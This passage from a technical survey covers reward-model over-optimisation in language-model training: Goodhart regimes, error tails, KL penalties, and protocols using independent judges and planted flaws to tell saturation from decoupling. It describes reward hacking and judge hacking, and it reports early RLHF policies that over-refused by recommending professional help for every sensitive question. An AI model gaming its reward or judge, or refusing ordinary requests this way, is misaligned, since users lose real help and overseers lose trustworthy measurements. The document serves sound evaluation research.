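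Earlier work on direct preference methods shows that data only loosely determine the formula. These methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested three such methods, each at seven strengths of KL constraint, and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

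The win rate typically rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the shape used for best-of-n, fit the data about as well as that formula. The win rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss, hardly declined. Each evaluation used 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which makes a shallow fall hard to distinguish from a plateau.

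Over-optimisation can thus occur without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to how little the preference data constrain the policy. Suppose the data contain two comparisons, and answer A is preferred to B in one and B to A in the other. The DPO loss is then equally low for a policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B and for one that almost always gives an answer C that nobody judged.

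A plateau can also come from the choice of horizontal axis. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would have done. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. The gold score of a run with a strong penalty levels off when plotted against training steps, but when plotted against KL, the run ends partway along the curve, perhaps while the gold score is still rising. Gold scores should therefore be plotted against KL or the proxy score before anyone interprets a plateau.

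### A plateau caused by too few labels

Aouad and colleagues connect the height of the curve to the amount of preference data. Under the upper limit quoted in the previous section, the gain in true value grows at most roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. The log M term comes from the amount of data, and the K term comes from the optimisation pressure.

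The KL part follows from the assumption that true values are normally distributed. Shifting a normal distribution up by δ standard deviations produces a KL divergence of δ²/2 nats, so a divergence of K nats can raise the average by at most √(2K) standard deviations. The other part follows from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and if a fraction p of responses is relevant to a given prompt, about 2pM of those are candidates for an answer. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, a policy picks the best of about 2pM candidates, which lies at most about √(2 log 2pM) standard deviations above the mean.

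With p = 0.01 and 1,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising at about 3 nats (n ≈ 56), when it reaches 2.5 standard deviations. With 100,000 comparisons, it keeps rising until 7.6 nats (n ≈ 5,400) and reaches 3.9 standard deviations. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so a developer cannot use the theory to decide where to stop. But the plateau in this model cannot be saturation. A normal distribution has no maximum, so there is always a better response to find.

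To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used them to select among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. The R² of 97% to 99% quoted in the previous section is for the fit between that peak and √log M when the labels always matched the gold scores. With realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, R² was 95% to 96%.

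The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. With noise-free labels, √log M and log M were too close to separate for the smallest proxy (R² of 0.992 and 0.990), but √log M fitted significantly better for the larger proxies. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse in every setting.

All the proxies selected from the same responses. If a proxy trained on 300,000 comparisons reaches a higher gold score than one trained on 600, the pool contained better responses that the smaller dataset was not enough to identify. The peak reached with 600 comparisons was therefore not saturation, even if the curve around it looked flat. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that their reward models were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while using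 four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

Three features of the experiments limit how far the law generalises. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the law may not hold for a team that adds comparisons on prompts it already has. Their version of reinforcement learning only reweighted responses from the starting policy. Because it could not produce new kinds of response, it could not show whether actual training would lower the average true value of responses with a given score. Finally, the gold scores on the four prompts they examined were skewed towards low values, whereas the theory assumes a normal distribution. If real scores have an upper limit, enough labels and samples would eventually bring the policy close to it, and true value would saturate after all.

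### How many times the curve can turn

A developer who sees true value fall may want to know whether it could recover at a larger n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem that would settle the matter. It says that for best-of-n and similar methods, true value as a function of pressure either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. That leaves four regimes:

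- steady improvement
- a rise followed by a fall, which they call reward hacking
- a fall followed by a rise, which they call reward grokking
- decline from the start

The regime is supposed to follow from the value-at-score curve, which plots true value against score percentile. If the curve rises at the lowest scores and falls at the highest, optimisation leads to reward hacking. In their toy example, a response at percentile x (from 0 to 1) has a true value proportional to x¹²(1 − x), so true value rises until about the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the 100th. On a scale where the best response is worth 1, a single draw averages 0.19. The best-of-n average peaks at 0.68 for n = 12 and 13 and falls to 0.32 by n = 80.

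The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the bottom half of responses by score are worth 0, those from the 50th to the 95th percentile are worth 1, those from the 95th to the 99.9th are worth 0.2, and the top 0.1% are worth 1 again. The average true value of the selected response is then:

| n | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
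| Mean true value | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

This reward is bounded, yet the curve turns twice, so a bounded reward does not guarantee a single turn. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve can have no more turning points than the value-at-score curve. A single turn is therefore guaranteed only if the value-at-score curve turns at most once. An evaluator who has measured true value only up to n = 64 has no guarantee that it will keep rising or falling beyond that point.

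The slopes at the two ends are also unreliable for small n. Suppose true value climbs from 0 to 1 over the lowest quarter of scores and then declines linearly to 0. The end slopes predict a rise and then a fall, but best-of-2 already averages 0.42, below the 0.50 of a single draw. For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano and colleagues show that best-of-2 beats a single draw if and only if a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. Reward model benchmarks usually report this pairwise accuracy, so a good result shows that the curve starts by rising but gives little information about how it ends.

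Khalaf and colleagues also found varied shapes in real reward models. They trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, with and without added label noise, and used them to select among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The rise and subsequent fall in true value was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less data. In some runs true value declined from the start, while in others it fell or stayed flat at low and middling n and then rose at high n. A flat stretch is therefore not enough to show that the reward is saturated.

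### What a fall proves and a plateau does not

A genuine fall in true value proves that there is headroom. If best-of-4 has a higher average true value than best-of-64, a selector with access to true value could do at least as well with 64 responses as best-of-4 does, by considering only the first four. So the headroom at n = 64 is at least as large as the fall. The same reasoning applies when true value falls during training, because an earlier checkpoint has already produced better responses than the current policy. Pure saturation requires that almost nothing be left to gain, so a substantial fall rules it out.

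Under best-of-n, a fall also shows that the value-at-score curve slopes down somewhere, which points to decoupling. Reinforcement learning needs one more check, because the average score can rise while some responses get lower scores. In the earlier example, scores of 0, 1 and 3 were worth 0, 0.8 and 1, so a policy that always scores 1 has a true value of 0.8. If training leads it to score 3 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half, its average score rises to 1.5 and its true value falls to 0.5. The reward still ranks every response correctly, but true value falls because training improved responses to some prompts at the expense of others. Comparing scores prompt by prompt would reveal this.

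The fall must also be larger than the measurement error, and choosing the peak after seeing the curve makes a fall look bigger than it is. Gui and colleagues use confidence intervals that allow for that choice. Only one of their 16 tests on mathematics problems showed a clear fall, and in that test a reward model called Tulu scored answers without being given the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at n = 256, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 8.8 points. When the model was given the questions, the peak moved to n = 64 and there was no clear fall. On a public collection with 32 responses per prompt, clear falls were rare and occurred only in code generation. That is some reassurance for small n, but 32 responses are too few to reveal a problem confined to the top 0.1% of scores.

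A plateau is not comparable proof of any one cause. It can come from saturation, a lack of labels, a broad peak, a KL penalty that has stopped the policy from moving, or a judge that cannot distinguish between good responses. Even simple random noise can produce one. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, true value levels off below the best available. Suppose half of all responses are correct, a correct one has a true value of 1 and an incorrect one 0, and the error has a scale of 1. At any given score above 1, a response is correct with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%. As n grows, accuracy approaches 73% and never exceeds it, although almost every batch of responses contains a correct one. The average curve looks the same as that of a saturated reward on a task where 73% is the highest achievable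 accuracy.

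## What the reward model's errors at high scores imply

Heavy optimisation draws nearly all its responses from the far end of the score distribution. Best-of-1,000 usually returns a response from the top few tenths of a percent, so the reward model's errors on ordinary responses hardly affect the result. To see why the top matters so much, split the score into two parts:

signal = true value + error

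A response can score very high because it is very good or because the reward model greatly overrates it. Which explanation is more common among the highest-scoring responses depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed. A value 5 standard deviations above its mean turns up about once in 3.5 million draws, and a value 10 above about once in 10^23. Power laws are heavy-tailed, so large values are much less rare. If an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, it exceeds 5 once in 125 draws and 10 once in 1,000, which is only eight times rarer. The exponential distribution is the borderline case and counts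 as light-tailed.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out what happens when the error is independent of true value. For example, suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table shows the average true value of the top-scoring responses under three kinds of error. The normal and exponential errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The power-law error exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)³ and has a standard deviation of only 0.09.

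| Responses kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The reward with power-law errors does best under mild selection and worst under strong selection, so someone who tested only at small n would choose the wrong reward for strong selection.

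The columns differ because different kinds of error overshoot a threshold by different amounts. Suppose we keep only responses that score at least 2. A worthless response needs an error of at least 2, while a perfect response, worth 1, needs an error of only 1. Exponential errors overshoot every threshold by the same amount on average, so the two responses have the same average score among those kept, and the score no longer indicates true value. These power-law errors overshoot by half the threshold on average. The worthless response then averages a score of 3 and the perfect one 2.5, so among the responses kept, a higher score points to a worse response. Normal errors overshoot a high threshold by less than a low one, so better responses still average higher scores.

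El-Mhamdi and Hoang track the correlation between signal and true value among the top-scoring responses. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when that correlation drops to about zero and further optimisation is useless, and a strong Goodhart's law when it turns negative and further optimisation is harmful. The exponential column shows the weak law and the power-law column shows the strong one. The damage in the power-law column is limited, because the average value falls towards 0.5, the value of a random response.

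Weak Goodhart looks like saturation on a plot, as did the plateau from Laplace errors in the previous section. The exponential column is flat from about the top 20% onwards, but the top 1% of responses by true value average 0.995, which leaves headroom of 0.19, so the reward has decoupled. About 8% of the top-scoring responses are also worth less than 0.5, whereas under saturation nearly all would be close to the best available.

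### What a KL penalty prevents

Kwa and colleagues showed that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning protects against these errors if the error is independent of true value and its tail is light enough. The optimal policy weights each response by e^(signal/β), which is e^(value/β) times e^(error/β). Because the error is independent of true value, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of true values. The policy therefore reaches the same average true value as one trained on true value itself with the same β, although its KL divergence from the reference policy is larger. As β shrinks, this average approaches the best available value, or grows without limit if true value has no upper limit.

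This argument works only if the average of e^(error/β) is finite for every β. If the errors have an exponential tail, that average is infinite when β is small enough, so the argument covers only tails thinner than exponential, although the paper states the result for light tails in general.

With heavy tails, the average of e^(error/β) is infinite for every β, and the penalty stops working. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. Suppose scores exceed x with probability 1/x³. The starting policy then scores above 10,000 once in 10^12 responses. A new policy that does so once in 1,000 responses, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 15 points at a cost of about

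0.001 × log(0.001/10^−12) ≈ 0.02 nats

If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats. Despite this gain, 999 of every 1,000 responses are as good as before, so the average true value has barely changed if true value is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. A training run would almost never sample a response with a probability of 10^−12, so it would have nothing to reinforce. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on training dynamics. Their second model of optimisation avoids this difficulty by discarding every response that scores below a threshold and raising the threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a regular heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than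 the tail of true value, average true value returns to its starting level as the threshold rises.

### Four combinations that produce fewer than four curves

The outcome also depends on whether true value has an upper limit. It does on a task where answers are either right or wrong, but not in models that treat quality as normally distributed. For independent errors, increasingly strict selection has these effects:

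| | Error tail thinner than exponential | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| **True value bounded** | Rises towards the maximum and levels off there | Can rise at first, then returns to the starting average |
| **True value unbounded** | Keeps rising, usually more and more slowly | Keeps rising if true value has the much heavier tail; returns to the starting average if the error does |

Only the top-left cell is saturation, but others resemble it. In the earlier case, where true value and error are both normal with equal variance, going from best-of-1,000 to best-of-2,000 raises expected true value by only about 0.14 standard deviations, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a plateau. In the heavy-tailed column, measurements taken on either side of the peak can also look flat, and once true value starts to fall, the bounded and unbounded cases look alike.

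Exponential errors add another plateau in both rows. With bounded true value, the plateau is the 0.81 from the earlier example. If true value is normal with variance σ² and the error is exponential with mean 1/λ, average true value levels off at λσ² above its starting point, even though true value has no upper limit.

### What researchers have measured

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama text looked approximately normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were also normal, but random tokens don't represent language model output well.

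Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, although a better search might have found a sequence that is easier to exploit.

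These tests measured only the score, which is the sum of the true value and the error. A light-tailed score suggests that the error is light-tailed too, because a heavy tail in the error would have to be cancelled by a heavy tail in the true value. But a light-tailed score cannot show that the error is independent of the true value.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they therefore had to create them by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these transformed rewards with GRPO and a KL penalty, and used a stronger reward model to supply the gold score on 128 held-out prompts. The gold score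 rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point.

The transformation preserves the ranking of responses, so best-of-n would have picked the same ones before and after it, and a best-of-n test could not have predicted the collapse. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores, and a few enormous ones can dominate an update. Capping the reward is a possible remedy because it limits their size.

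Zhang, Li and colleagues also obtained heavy tails without transforming the reward. They trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which received only the response's token numbers and not the prompt. With a KL penalty, the reward kept rising while the score from an outside reward model rose and then declined. This setup is unrealistic for training a useful assistant, and the outside reward model was older and smaller. Still, the experiment shows that a tail measured on a starting policy's responses may differ from the tail on the responses that optimisation reaches.

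Tails also vary widely between prompts, as Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found in *Best-of-Tails* when they estimated them separately for 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each. But they use "heavy tail" in a different sense. They rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1, and call the tail heavy when many responses score near 1. This could happen because many responses are excellent or because the reward model cannot separate the good ones, so a heavy tail in this sense doesn't distinguish saturation from decoupling. None of these studies has measured the tail of the error itself, which would require trustworthy true values for the highest-scoring responses.

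### When the error depends on true value

If the error is independent of true value, best-of-n can never do worse on average than a single random response, because a better response is more likely to be selected whatever errors the others receive. Independent errors, whatever their distribution, therefore cannot explain the best-of-n runs described in the previous section, in which Khalaf and colleagues found that true value declined from the start.

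Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that error and true value were dependent in the experiments where Gao and colleagues measured falling gold scores. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, and independent light-tailed errors should not cause a fall. If the two are dependent, a policy optimised for high error may produce features that people dislike. Kwa and colleagues do not rule out the alternative that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones did not.

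Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. They first let true value and error be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. At high scores, each extra point of signal then brings

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of true value. They assume that true value varies more than the error (a > b), which makes this positive, so true value keeps growing. Without that condition it can be negative: a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 give −0.25. But a + c is the covariance between true value and signal, so it is negative only if the signal already ranks ordinary responses more wrongly than rightly. A basic accuracy test would expose such a reward model before anyone trained against it.

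Dependence is much harder to spot when the variables are not jointly normal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores every response exactly right unless its true value lies between −1 and 1, where it adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet responses that score at least 1 have an average true value of 0.74, and those that score at least 4 average only 0.32. Fewer than one in 500 of the latter really are worth 4 or more; the rest are mediocre responses with lucky errors. (Kwa and colleagues say that the average tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually creeps back up to 1, because mediocre responses worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors, but it still never exceeds that level for long, however good the best responses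 are.)

Heavy-tailed errors can do more damage when they favour bad responses. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, true value averages 1 at the start and cannot go below 0, and the worst responses have the largest errors. Average true value then falls towards 0 as the score rises, instead of returning to 1. If the smallest possible error is 1, responses scoring above 100 have an average true value of about 1/10,000 when the probability of large errors falls with the square of their size, and about 1/1,000,000 when it falls with the cube. The thinner tail does more harm because a response with a large error is then even more likely to be worthless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which true value has no lower limit and falls without end, even though the error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality.

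These papers define the labels differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it "benign" when the correlation vanishes but true value still reaches its maximum, as with normally distributed errors. They use "weak" whenever true value stays below its maximum and reserve "strong" for a fall to the minimum. The power-law column in the first table is therefore strong by the 2024 definition but weak by theirs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) keeps the 2024 meanings, which are more useful for deciding whether to stop a run because they separate wasted optimisation from harmful optimisation.

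### Ranking errors among the best responses

Error tails describe how large mistakes are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, look instead at which responses the reward puts in the wrong order. They measure true value as a percentile, so it is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and assume that the signal has the same distribution but may assign its scores to the wrong responses. Let v(u) be the true value of responses with score u. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty,

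average true value = ∫ v(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with both integrals running from 0 to 1

The KL divergence depends only on the distribution of scores, so it is the same however badly the reward ranks the responses and can't be used to detect ranking errors.

Errors near the top of the score range dominate because each response is weighted by e^(u/β). At β = 0.1, a response scoring 1 gets 148 times the weight of one scoring 0.5, and the top tenth of scores supplies 63% of the policy's responses, even though the policy has moved only 1.3 nats.

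Now suppose the reward ranks the bottom 1 − c of responses correctly and the top share c in exactly reverse order. The highest score goes to a response with a true value of 1 − c, the worst in the top group. As β approaches zero, nearly all the weight falls on the highest score, so average true value approaches 1 − c. The formula gives the following path:

| β | KL (nats) | Correct ranking | Top 10% reversed | Top 50% reversed |
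|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 0.04 | 2.22 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Limit | No upper limit | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

When the reward reverses half the ranking, true value clearly falls. When it reverses only the top tenth, true value peaks at about 0.93 and settles at 0.90, which would look like a plateau in many evaluations. If the reward shuffled the top tenth at random instead, true value would level off at 0.95 and never fall.

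Percentiles can make these losses look smaller than they are. If only the best 5% of responses solve a problem, a policy that settles at the 90th percentile never solves it. An evaluator who sees the plateau at 0.90 might call it saturation, even though all the correct solutions rank higher.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also calculate the reverse case, in which a reward ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly. This reward comes close to the ideal curve at moderate KL, which is another reason not to judge a reward by its pairwise accuracy. The theorem assumes that responses of equal quality get equal scores and that training reaches the exact optimum, neither of which holds exactly in practice.

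### Features the reward leaves out

A reward without random error can also fail because it ignores something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes that are all good to have but compete for limited resources. The reward includes only some of them. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the optimiser can reduce it and use the freed resources for an attribute the reward includes. So if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there.

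Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the reward counts only revenue and engagement. At first, moving resources towards these two helps, and true value reaches 20 when all four are at 5. Continuing until the reward is at its maximum gives 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, assuming that no attribute can go below zero. The reward has then risen from 2 to 14.1, while true value has fallen to 14.1, below its initial 16.

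The error here is the reward minus the total, so it equals the negative sum of the omitted attributes. It rises from −14 to 0 because diversity and well-being fall to zero. Scarcity alone makes the error depend on which attributes the policy reduces, even with no heavy tail in the error.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes true value below any chosen level. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the result depends on whether the attributes the reward omits can fall far enough. In one of Neth's examples, true value is x + y, the reward counts only x, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to 20. Starting from x = y = 2, optimisation ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, so true value rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. Starting from x = y = 3, it falls from 6 to about 4.25. Neth also points out that the theorem's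 main condition excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although such measures can show the same decline.

Neth proposes two conditions that are easier to interpret. If every best possible state keeps some omitted attribute above its minimum, optimising the reward cannot end at a best state, so true value could still be higher. If some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and reducing it to that minimum would leave things worse than at the start whatever else improved, optimisation must eventually take true value below its starting level. Both conditions describe only where optimisation ends, not when true value begins to decline. In the recommendation example, true value rose by a quarter before it fell.

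## Testing the highest-scoring responses with independent judges

To measure the reward's errors at the top of the score range, evaluators need trustworthy estimates of the true value of responses that score higher than almost anything in the reward model's training data. In practice, they get these from judges that played no part in training. A judge can be a person or another model, and it only has to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't need to give a calibrated rating.

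### The procedure

1. Choose a few hundred prompts that training did not use and about four checkpoints, including the starting policy and the final one. Sample many responses to each prompt from each checkpoint.
2. Score every response with the training reward. For each prompt, pool the responses from all checkpoints, rank them by score and divide the ranking into bands, such as the bottom half, the next 30%, the next 15% and the top 5%.
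3. Fix one reference response per prompt, such as a typical response from the starting policy. Have the judges compare it with responses from every band and checkpoint. Show each pair in both orders, and hide the scores and checkpoints.
4. For each checkpoint, plot the win rate against the reference, band by band.

This gives a value-at-score curve for each checkpoint, with win rate as a proxy for true value. Because the bands come from a pooled ranking, each band covers the same scores at every checkpoint. If the starting policy's responses in the top band win 70% of their comparisons and the final policy's win only 55%, the curve has dropped, and a high score indicates less true value than it did before training. The starting policy seldom reaches the top band, so this comparison may take several hundred samples per prompt.

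A weak reference can create a false plateau. If top-band responses already beat the reference 97% of the time, even a large improvement can raise the win rate by only three percentage points. The evaluator should then switch to a stronger reference or compare the top responses with one another.

The test needs to cover more than the top few percent of scores. In the percentile model from the previous section, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a reward gives nearly optimal results if it ranks the top 40% of responses correctly, however badly it ranks the rest.

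### Two agreement rates

To find out why a curve is flat at the top, an evaluator can take pairs of high-scoring responses to the same prompt whose scores clearly differ. Two judges independently pick the better response in each pair. The evaluator then calculates how often the judges agree with each other, and how often a judge prefers the response that the reward model scored higher. Guessing would give 50% for both.

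| Judge with judge | Reward model with judge | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | The reward still ranks the best responses usefully |
| 80% | 50% | The signal has decoupled |
| 80% | 35% | The signal has decoupled, and a higher score now points to a worse response |
| 52% | 51% | Saturation or an evaluator ceiling |

At 80% and 50%, the judges see differences in quality that the score does not track, so choosing by their verdict would give better responses than choosing by score, as in world B of the earlier example. At 52% and 51%, the judges have no consistent preference, either because the responses are about equally good or because the judges cannot see the differences.

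The second rate needs care when the first is low. Suppose each judge picks the truly better response with probability a, and the judges' errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability a² + (1 − a)². An agreement rate of 80% implies that a is about 89%, and a perfect reward model would then agree with each judge 89% of the time. An agreement rate of 52% implies that a is only 60%, so even a perfect reward model would reach just 60%. A result of 51% is therefore weak evidence against the reward. The same assumptions give an estimate of the reward model's own accuracy r:

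2r − 1 = (2 × reward–judge agreement − 1) / √(2 × judge–judge agreement − 1)

For 80% and 50%, r is 50%. For 80% and 60%, it is about 63%. For 52% and 51%, r is 55%, but the denominator is so small that a sampling error of a few points makes the estimate useless.

Judges can agree strongly even when the differences between responses are small. For example, they may all prefer a response with a slightly better opening sentence, although users would hardly notice. To show that meaningful room for improvement remains, the evaluator should also ask judges how much better the preferred responses are, or check whether those responses succeed at the task more often.

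### How many pairs

Suppose an evaluator wants to tell an agreement rate p from the 50% expected by chance, with a 5% significance level (two-sided) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number of pairs is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For p = 60%, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39 and the denominator is 0.1, which gives about 194 pairs. Detecting 80% takes 20 pairs and 70% takes 47, but 55% takes 783 and 52% about 4,900. A few hundred pairs can therefore reveal a serious failure of the reward, but proving that two judges agree slightly more often than chance usually takes too many to be practical.

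A reward model may be better or worse than chance even if the test doesn't detect a difference from 50%. If the model agrees with the judge on exactly half of 194 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 57%. The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, so the evaluator should use one pair per prompt, because the judgments on ten pairs from the same prompt may all depend on the same fact.

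Judges also need testing on examples that weren't used to tune them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge's instructions on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. With the same instructions, it matched them 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. An evaluator who had checked the judge only on the tuning examples would have blamed the reward for the judge's mistakes.

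### Planting known flaws

When judges cannot agree on which responses are best, planting flaws helps to distinguish saturation from an evaluator ceiling. The experimenter copies some top-scoring responses and adds one known flaw to each copy, such as a wrong dose, a missing step or an incorrect final sum. The judges then compare each copy with its original, without knowing about the change.

Suppose the judges split 52% to 48% on ordinary top-scoring pairs but choose a sound original over a copy with a planted flaw 90% of the time. They can see flaws of that size, so the ordinary differences are probably smaller, which supports saturation. If they choose the original only 55% of the time, they are missing known errors, and their near-even split on ordinary pairs is weak evidence about the responses. Planting flaws of several sizes shows roughly how small a flaw the judges can detect.

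A judge that catches errors may still be unable to tell a good answer from an excellent one. The evaluator should therefore plant improvements as well as errors, for example by having an expert revise some top responses. If the judges reliably prefer the revised versions, better responses exist and the judges can recognise them.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measures discrimination, for judges that accept or reject single responses, as the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. A judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones scores only 0.05. In the experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model judged its own answers to school mathematics problems. Its discrimination was 0.31 on answers from the starting policy and 0.06 after training against its own verdicts. The flaw check should therefore use responses from late in training,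 because a judge that passes the check on early responses may fail it on later ones.

Flaws that an evaluator invents may also be easier to spot than those that training produces. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives a typical example of a flaw produced by training, from small policies trained on similar problems. One solution correctly counted 5, 8 and 28 pictures for three children but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and a much larger judge accepted it. To include such errors, an evaluator can mix questions with known answers into the test and have judges compare the policy's own right and wrong solutions.

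### Held-out reward models

A second reward model trained on different data is a cheap judge. Bai and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons in half, trained one set of preference models on each half, and optimised policies against models from the first set only. They scored the policies with both sets throughout training. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

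The two scores agreed closely at first but separated as training continued, with the held-out models' score the lower of the two. Larger preference models were more robust. A growing gap is a sign of decoupling, because part of the gain depends on quirks of one half of the data. The absence of a gap doesn't rule out decoupling, because the two models may share blind spots. Bai and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, which also applies to a gold model and its proxy.

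They also tested a later preference model on three sets of human comparisons. It predicted people's choices 74% of the time on pairs of ordinary responses, 70% on pairs that included responses chosen by best-of-n, and 67% on pairs from policies already trained with RLHF. They took the fall to mean that better responses are harder to tell apart, but the model could also have been worse at judging them. If agreement between people on the same pairs fell by a similar amount, that would point to smaller differences between the responses, whereas steady agreement would point to a failing preference model.

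Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare checkpoints. The policies improved considerably, but less than the preference models predicted. One cause was a shift in the kind of response the preference models had to score.

The test should also analyse different kinds of prompt separately. In an earlier stage of the same project, policies scored near the top on harmlessness but were still ordinary on helpfulness. Many of these policies answered every remotely sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. Annotators had picked the more harmful of two responses on such prompts, so the data showed what to avoid but not what an excellent answer looked like. An average over all prompts would have mixed over-optimised harmlessness with helpfulness that could still improve.

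### A three-judge panel for rubric rewards

Mahmoud and colleagues used independent judges to test the rubric rewards described earlier. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 scientific prompts. A verifier model decided which rubric criteria each response met. In each field, one run used GPT-4o mini as a weak verifier and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the responses to 300 test prompts against the same rubrics.

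The panel members agreed with one another far more often than the weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, agreed with them. On responses from the starting policy, each member matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, compared with 76% to 83% for GPT-4o mini. This gap showed a weakness in the verifier before training began, but not whether training would make the policy exploit it.

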